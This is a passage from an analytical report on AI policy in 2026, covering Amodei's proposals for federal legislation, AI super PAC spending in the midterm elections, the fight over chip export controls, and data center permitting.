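In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved from coordination among companies toward legislation, outlining five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei's December post described the speed limits as waiting periods and linked pacing to blocking models on safety grounds. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

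The December post added a promise that Anthropic would support the five elements with federal law serving mainly as a floor, so that states could set stricter rules. Its June framework had allowed a sufficiently strong federal law to displace state rules on the functions it covered, and the draft bill went further in displacing them. Amodei predicted several intense months of lawmaking and said he would be deeply involved, so the promise can be checked against the bills Anthropic supports in 2027.

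### The antitrust waiver

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a pact to release better products more slowly is the kind of agreement it is meant to prevent. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In its June blueprint, OpenAI had asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share threat intelligence and testing methods.

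On 18 September, days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. To win, the subscribers will need to show that an agreement existed, and executives can praise the same essay without having made one. But the suit gives company lawyers reason to worry about detailed talks, which helps Amodei's case for a waiver.

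Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The seriousness of the charge depends on what the exemption would cover. Companies that exchange test results or warn each other about attacks pose little threat to competition. If they also agreed on when to release models, they could keep prices high and shut out rivals in the name of safety, and an exemption would make it harder to sue them. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

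### The limits proposed by Altman and Brockman

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

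This was a stronger commitment than anything in OpenAI's June blueprint, which let a developer release a model regardless of what CAISI found. But OpenAI had also written in June that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI. Limits that the developers negotiate among themselves would meet that standard only if a government adopted them. Without that, a company could also leave the agreement whenever it fell behind.

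Any such limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it much better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

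## Super PACs and the 2026 elections

OpenAI and Anthropic published their plans for federal regulation in an election year, while people connected with both companies were paying to influence the congressional elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, accounted for about three-quarters of that spending.

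### The example of crypto

Cryptocurrency companies had already tried this kind of campaign in 2024. Their super PAC, Fairshake, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules for crypto and supported friendly ones in both parties. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, according to Fortune (2025). When Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto skeptic, lost his seat that November, Fairshake took credit almost immediately (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

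Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending. The spending may have helped, but Trump also supported crypto and his party had just won both chambers, so the law might have passed anyway.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model and shares a strategist with it, Josh Vlasto.

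### Leading the Future

The network started in August 2025 with a promise of more than $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Stan, though other accounts credit the $50 million to their firm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million. CNBC's list of donors also includes the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

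The network's announced totals are much higher than those in the super PAC's filings. By April 2026, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But the main super PAC had reported raising only $75.8 million by the end of June, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Money raised by the affiliates may explain much of the gap, and the announced total may also include unpaid pledges.

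Leading the Future works through two super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican races, and a dark money group, Build American AI. Vlasto told CNBC that the network wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and is not against state laws, citing its support for the final version of New York's RAISE Act. But Build American AI has opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams. The network seems willing to accept a mild state law while working for a federal law that would replace it.

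Some of its advertisements did not mention AI. Before the March primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that presented Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in it, only a mention of technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but voters who saw the advertisement learned almost nothing about what its sponsors wanted from him, so his victory doesn't show that voters shared the sponsors' views on AI.

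### Brockman's money and OpenAI's

OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC and has no employee-funded political committee, according to Particle's *OpenAI Distances Itself From Cofounder’s Political Donations*. Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the developers, executives and investors who together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups, but the known gifts to Leading the Future came from Brockman and his wife.

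After employees complained, OpenAI published a statement that the Brockmans had acted "in a personal capacity" and that the company "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes that the company has been candid and describes a tense May 2026 meeting where staff pressed Chris Lehane to explain the company's relationship with LTF.

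Ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC Leading the Future had become. He and his wife had given half of the $50 million that the group had said they would give, and he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) relays the message from the *New York Times*. Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules.

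Brockman's gift to Leading the Future was personal, so it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than a company gift would be. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois audit law in the same month that its staff were complaining about the super PAC. But Brockman helps run OpenAI, and legislators who knew where the super PAC's money came from could reasonably doubt that the company's endorsements fully represented its leaders' position.

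The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, in September 2025. This was nearly a quarter of what the committee raised between July and late December, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. Before that, the most Brockman had contributed to a political campaign was about $2,700, according to The Independent. The size and timing suggest he wanted to support a president friendly to AI companies, but they don't show that he got any particular decision in return.

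### Public First and Anthropic

Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Its super PACs are Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The network also includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, headed by Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to CNBC.

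Public First wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws. But Carson accepts preemption if Congress adopts a "comprehensive federal approach", so the two networks disagree mainly about how much federal regulation should accompany preemption.

Anthropic gave Public First Action at least $20 million but barred it from spending the money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money. The restriction on Anthropic's gift has limited effect, because a group that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. The nonprofit does not name its donors, and the public knows about Anthropic's gift only because the company disclosed it. Carson says employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have also given.

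Judged by corporate donations alone, Anthropic supported its network more directly than OpenAI did, since OpenAI isn't known to have given company money to either side. Anthropic's donation fits its public support for regulation. It also means that a group campaigning for tougher rules depends partly on a company that would have to follow them.

### Meta's committees

Meta used company money and focused on the states. In June 2026, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, listed four Meta committees and counted only $1.9 million in spending by them. Forge the Future spent on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow on races in Illinois. American Tech Excellence, with $45 million, and META California, with $20 million, were dormant. Google and Meta also jointly backed another super PAC, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape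 Congress* (2026).

Meta's focus on state legislatures makes sense because states were passing AI laws, and the company had asked the White House for federal action against differing state rules. The large sums it left unspent may also have mattered, since legislators could see that the money was available to use against them.

### The race for New York's 12th District

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary would effectively choose its next representative. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a leading candidate. According to CNBC, Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a tougher version of the law than the one Governor Hochul signed.

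Think Big bought the advertisements and mailings against Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent the most in his favor. Guardrails Alliance, a committee called Dream NYC, and You Can Push Back also supported him. You Can Push Back is a super PAC that focuses mainly on AI regulation and gets its money from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor.

Press accounts give totals from $21 million to $27 million because they include different committees:

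| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $8.15 million | Think Big against Bores |
| About $13.2 million | Public First for Bores, implied by subtracting $8.15 million from the two networks' total |
| $21.3 million | The two networks together |
| $19.4 million | All AI-focused super PACs for Bores |
| About $27.5 million | All AI-focused super PACs on both sides |

Sledge calculated the $21.3 million from Federal Election Commission records. AIChief reports the $8.15 million and $19.4 million figures, citing Transformer. Subtracting $13.2 million from $19.4 million leaves about $6 million for the smaller committees, which Sledge's total excludes.

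Stan puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million, still nearly $2 million more than Sledge's total implies. Identical entries in the filings may explain the difference. White's tracker, Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, shows several for Jobs and Democracy PAC, including two digital advertising purchases of $294,142 on 17 June. These may be separate purchases of the same size or one purchase that the committee reported twice, and analysts who treat them differently will get different totals.

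By early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had recorded only $9.67 million in spending across both sides, so nearly two-thirds of the final sum came in the last few weeks. The tracker also shows that employees of AI companies gave directly to Bores's campaign, including $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI.

Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came a close second. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher used his victory speech to tell the "two big AI companies" he would not take his cues from either. Her title overstates the companies' role, because nobody can trace either company's own money to the race. OpenAI says it gave to no super PAC, and Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in elections.

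### Why the result is hard to read

Leading the Future's target lost, but the seat went to Lasher, who had similar views. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. The $8 million did not keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, but it may have succeeded if the aim was to punish one legislator for writing a tough bill.

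Even that limited success is uncertain, because Bores might have lost anyway. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin favors the same kind of laws as Bores, so he has reason to see it this way. When Axios asked Vlasto about the result, he said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

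The race therefore can't show how many votes either network changed. Researchers would need polls from before and after each wave of advertising, and would still have to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the publicity and donations the attacks brought Bores.

### The general election

The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge found that 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular the industry had become. On The Intercept's podcast, he suggested another motive, that a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation may be as useful as a majority that can pass laws.

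Although the spending favored safe seats, some of it went to candidates who were not certain to win. A primary in a safe seat can be close, and the winner will almost certainly enter Congress. Fox News reported that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans who faced primary challengers in reliably Republican districts. Money can buy more influence in these primaries than in November, when each party's voters mostly stay loyal.

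In June, Altman said he didn't plan to donate in the midterms, according to 格隆汇's *OpenAI CEO奥特曼：不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐款* (2026). In October, he told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working, according to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), which carries the remark in Russian translation. The interview appeared within a week of the news that Brockman had stopped giving to Leading the Future. Altman's remark shows that he wanted to distance himself from the spending, but he made it a month before the elections that would test whether the spending worked.

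In November, Leading the Future lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan. She lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million and says some of it supported her in the primary runoff, which she won.

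Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win his primary in Alabama, but he then lost to the Democratic incumbent. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost his seat.

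Neither network can learn much about its advertisements from these results. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their victories to anger about data centers, which voters also rejected in many local ballots. In a good year for Democrats, many Republicans would have lost regardless of AI money. White found that the crypto and AI committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but this is even less informative about AI, because $64 million of the $74.7 million they spent on losing candidates was crypto money in one Ohio race.

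The Intercept reported that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If a super PAC's report names only a new company, voters may not be able to tell who ultimately received the money. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The allegation remains unproven, and the Federal Election Commission is unlikely to rule on it quickly because of its backlog.

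### Why win rates are weak evidence

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting for theirs, according to CNBC. Every candidate backed by Public First had won except Bores. These win rates don't show how many of the candidates would have won without help.

Suppose a super PAC supports 90 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and ten who each have a 50 percent chance. Even if its money changes no votes, it should expect roughly 90 wins (85.5 from the favorites and five from the others), which it could advertise as a 90 percent success rate.

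Fairshake's 2026 results follow this pattern. It claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or 92 percent. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The record in competitive races doesn't measure the effect of the money either, because the candidates might have done better or worse without it.

Win-loss scoring also doesn't show how much a committee gained from a result. Citation Needed's *Elections* generally marks a committee's goal as achieved if a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. The Manhattan primary was a success for Leading the Future by that rule, although the winner had co-sponsored the same AI law as the loser.

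Losses are also weak evidence, because a committee that loses every close race may still have gained access to legislators in safe seats. Direct donations suggest that access matters to AI companies and executives. They gave $108,887 toward the campaign of Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and $104,300 toward that of House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. Neither needed help to keep his seat, but both could influence which bills reached a vote.

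### Deterring other legislators

A super PAC can also influence legislators it never attacks. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that much of this spending is about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that legislators who push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets, while Public First signaled that they can count on help. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter other lawmakers.

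Deterrence would begin when a legislator considering a strict bill sees what happened to Bores and estimates how likely similar treatment is and how much damage it would do. If the risk seemed too great, the legislator would weaken the bill or never introduce it. Leading the Future wouldn't need to spend any more money, so the deterrence would not appear in campaign finance records. A large reserve makes the threat more believable, and the network still had just over $20 million after the election.

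The threat depends on legislators believing the money can beat them. Brown's return to the Senate in 2026, despite more than $64 million in crypto industry spending against him, weakened that belief. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from fear and that legislators now have less reason to be afraid.

So far there is little sign that the attacks on Bores deterred other legislators. The Illinois House passed its AI audit law unanimously that spring, while Think Big was preparing or running its campaign against Bores. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his state Senate primary in June after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he promised to keep working on the issue. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it a month after Bores lost. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which made voting for it safer, and there is no way to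 count the bills that legislators decided not to write out of fear.

A better test would compare legislators who plan to run for Congress with colleagues who are retiring, since the prospective candidates should be more afraid of a federal super PAC. Researchers could record which legislators in each group had sponsored AI bills before the campaign against Bores, then check whether the prospective candidates dropped or softened their bills more often in the 2027 sessions. They would need to compare the bills' wording as well as their number, because a frightened sponsor might keep a bill's title but remove its penalties. They could also check whether these legislators had become less active in general by looking at their bills on subjects that AI super PACs ignore. Interviews and drafts obtained through public records requests could then help establish whether fear of the super PACs, rather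 than a governor's objections or ordinary bargaining, had caused the changes.

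## Export controls on AI chips

In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense bill. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter export restrictions, and Nvidia has fought them. The outgoing Congress may settle the dispute before newly elected members take their seats. Both companies say they want the United States to stay ahead of China, and each favors the policy that would help its own business.

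### What the controls restrict

Export controls are government limits on selling goods to certain countries or companies. AI chips matter because developers train and run large models on tens of thousands of them at a time, and China can't make enough good ones itself. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which it is not allowed to sell to China. A Chinese developer short of chips can still build a good model, but it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

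The Commerce Department mainly uses a performance score to decide which chips need an export license. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within the limits, scores about 2,400, and the H200 nearly 16,000. The score doesn't measure how fast a chip moves data to and from memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users. The H20 moves data about twice as fast as the A100, so it was more useful to Chinese companies than one would expect from its score.

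| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips | Chips above set limits on performance and connection speed needed a license for China; Nvidia sold versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Revised limits | The slower versions needed licenses too; Nvidia designed the H20 |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Would have capped chip sales to most countries and exempted 18 close partners; Commerce withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply |
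| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Sales to China stopped; the administration reversed course in July and then asked for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | H200 decision | Trump allowed sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote access rule | Companies need a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

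According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule deals with a gap in the earlier controls, which restricted chip shipments to China but did not stop Chinese developers from renting the same chips in other countries. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of such rentals in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

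### The bills before Congress

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would also have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
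- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment in China, including ASML's, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

On 3 December, Scott agreed to add the chip bills to the defense bill, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed. Trump had played down the Blackwell restrictions two days earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). But a Brookings Institution researcher expects him to sign the defense bill with the chip measures included, because he wants its military spending (quoted in Marketplace, 2026, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

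A scandal at Nvidia had given the bills new momentum. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. He says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. The affair is no evidence for or against his views on export policy, but because of it he had to defend them in public and under oath.

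### Anthropic's case

Dario Amodei defended export controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after the success of China's DeepSeek had led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get that many chips, it would have such AI too and might overtake the United States in military uses of it. If China couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a while. He thought DeepSeek had used some chips bought before the controls covered them, some that were still allowed and probably some that were smuggled. He wanted the government to ban exports of the H20 as well.

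That April, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to keep the diffusion rule, lower the number of chips that buyers in most countries could get without a license, and spend more on enforcement. As evidence of smuggling, it cited couriers who had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy belly and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales", and in May Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

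Huang no longer says this. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott at the December hearing, according to Mollman and Feldman. Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them to China. Anthropic was therefore right that smuggling was a real problem, but this doesn't settle whether the controls are wise, because the government could respond to smuggling by enforcing them better or by dropping them.

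### Nvidia's case

Huang assumes that Chinese developers will build AI with or without Nvidia's chips. He argues that if they use Nvidia's, they write software for Nvidia's systems, which makes switching expensive and gives the United States some influence over them. If they can't, they buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, which can spend the revenue on better chips and eventually compete with Nvidia outside China. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. At the hearing, he defended selling only older generations of chips, and only where the government allows it.

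In June 2025, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Under those conditions, most of the chips Nvidia sells add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips, as they would if Huawei lacked customers. Nvidia's argument that its sales hold Huawei back is stronger over a decade, because guaranteed customers would give Huawei both the money and the incentive to build more factories.

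The two men's forecasts therefore explain much of their disagreement. Amodei expects AI to become powerful enough to shift the military balance within a few years, so he places great value on even a temporary shortage of chips in China, even if it eventually makes Huawei stronger. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to worry about who supplies the world's chips in 2035. Amodei also wants to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which would make it harder for Huawei to replace Nvidia there.

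Another problem for Huang's argument is that American sales can't keep China dependent if Beijing won't let its companies rely on American chips. China's government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and when Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200 chips and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. Huang could answer that the controls gave Beijing a reason not to rely on American suppliers.

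### The GAIN AI Act

Congress had rejected a milder measure a year earlier. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, and the Senate included it in its version of the defense bill in October 2025. The Act called for Commerce to deny licenses for the most powerful chips, but its main mechanism was a rule about who could buy first. A company seeking a license to sell advanced chips to China, or to another country under an American arms embargo, would have had to certify that:

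- American customers had already had the chance to buy the chips;
- it had no backlog of American orders, and the sale would not delay any;
- it was not offering the foreign buyer better prices or terms.

Few American companies wanted the H20, so they would seldom have used their right to buy it first. The rule would have mattered much more for a chip like the H200, which both American and Chinese companies wanted. If an American startup was waiting for H200s, Nvidia would have had to supply it before a Chinese customer.

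Anthropic and Microsoft publicly supported the bill. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it supported the bill too, while Google and Meta had taken no position. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers in order to serve others, and that the bill tried to solve a problem that did not exist. White House officials urged Congress to reject the bill.

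On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Fortune (2025). The National (2025) reports that he pressed the senators to remove a provision from a bill. The same day, news came that congressional leaders had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill, so the meetings probably came too late to decide the matter, but Nvidia had been lobbying against the Act for months. Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Warren accused Huang of lobbying to kill a bipartisan bill. The following summer, in a statement published by the committee, she criticized him for dining privately with Republican senators after declining to testify in public.

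Nvidia clearly opposed the provision, but the effect of its lobbying is unclear because the White House was also opposed and could have blocked the provision without the company's help.

Huang's written testimony a year later makes Nvidia's opposition to the GAIN AI Act harder to explain. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) listed among his guiding principles that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first", which is very close to what the bill would have required. Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. He could consistently support the principle and oppose the paperwork, especially if Nvidia already served American customers first. But in that case, certifying that it did so would have been a small burden, unless the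 company expected American demand to absorb chips it hoped to sell to China.

### Where the other companies stand

OpenAI's position changed the most. In July 2024 Altman included export controls in his plan for keeping democracies ahead in AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to revise the diffusion rule so that a larger number of friendly countries could easily buy American chips. Two months later Altman told the Senate he was glad the administration was dropping the rule, though he accepted that some limits were necessary. OpenAI then announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi that needed American permission to import its chips. In August Altman told CNBC that his instinct was that chip controls on China don't work, but he did not ask the government to end them.

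Microsoft opposed the diffusion rule but backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given it priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. The diffusion rule's caps on chip sales would have limited Microsoft's expansion abroad. In February 2025 Brad Smith asked the Trump administration to remove the caps for countries such as Switzerland and India, where Microsoft was building or planning data centers, but he supported the rule's security requirements.

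Google warned the White House about the burden of chip rules on American cloud companies. It designs its own AI chips and rents them to customers, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do. Meta's submission to the White House dealt more with its downloadable models than with chips.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, has taken much the same position. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told senators in May 2025 that if American chips could not spread around the world, other countries' technology would replace them. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill.

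### Conviction or self-interest?

Almost every company's position on chips matches its commercial interest. Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors have fewer chips and if more of Nvidia's limited output goes to American buyers. Nvidia and AMD gain from selling to China. This doesn't prove that any of the companies is insincere or wrong. People with no chips or models to sell also support the controls. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, defended them before the Senate in June 2026, and *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) urged lawmakers to close the loopholes.

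A company's position is better evidence of conviction if the company keeps it when doing so costs money, held it before it became profitable, or states the same position in private as in public.

Anthropic partly passes the first test. In September 2025 it stopped selling its models to companies under Chinese control, wherever they were based. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. The ban also helped Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models on Claude's answers. After Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Amodei kept criticizing chip sales to China, at some risk to his relations with an investor and important supplier. The timing also counts slightly in his favor, since he asked the Senate for better security in the chip supply chain in 2023, when Chinese models threatened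 his business much less.

Anthropic has been less strict about money from other authoritarian countries. In a leaked July 2025 memo, Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states, although he had warned against giving authoritarian governments power over AI. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He distinguished taking Gulf money from building data centers there. That difference is real, but he still relaxed a principle when following it became expensive.

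Nvidia's private statements appear to differ from what its trade association said in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The association also speaks for companies that might find tracking harder than Nvidia does.

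Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, sat on the association's board and helped direct its lobbying to preserve sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, which relies on unnamed sources. If Foster and those sources are right, Nvidia helped run a campaign that said tracking might not be feasible, while its own engineers thought it was.

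Nvidia has recently accepted one safeguard that could cost it sales. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can help locate them. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might refuse it. But the announcement came three days before the hearing, when Congress was close to requiring tracking anyway. It would have been much stronger evidence of Nvidia's willingness to accept safeguards in 2025, when Huang was still saying that nobody was diverting chips.

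Nvidia predicts that export controls will strengthen Huawei. If Congress passes the three bills, Huawei's growth over the following 18 months could test that prediction. But the result will be hard to interpret, because the MATCH Act would restrict the equipment that Huawei's suppliers need while the AI Overwatch Act would send Huawei more customers.

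## Power, permits and public money for data centers

Data centers, the buildings where AI developers run their chips, need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked the federal government for help with all three. The companies disagreed over SB 1047 and chip exports, but their requests on data center construction are very similar.

### What it takes to build one

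Developers describe the size of a data center by the electricity it can draw, often in gigawatts (billions of watts). One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic predicted that training a single leading model would take a 5-gigawatt data center by 2028, enough to supply about 3.75 million homes. Anthropic also predicted that American AI as a whole would need at least 50 gigawatts by then.

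Anthropic described three kinds of approval that a project needs:

- land use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities, with separate permits for the data center, its power plants and its transmission lines;
- approval of new transmission lines, mostly by state commissions, which helps explain why new lines have taken more than ten years on average;
- connection to the grid, which typically takes four to six years for a new power plant.

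Developers need most of these approvals before they can start building, and construction can take another two years. Anthropic therefore calculated that a gigawatt-scale training site needed its permits by 2026 to open by 2028.

### OpenAI's letter of October 2025

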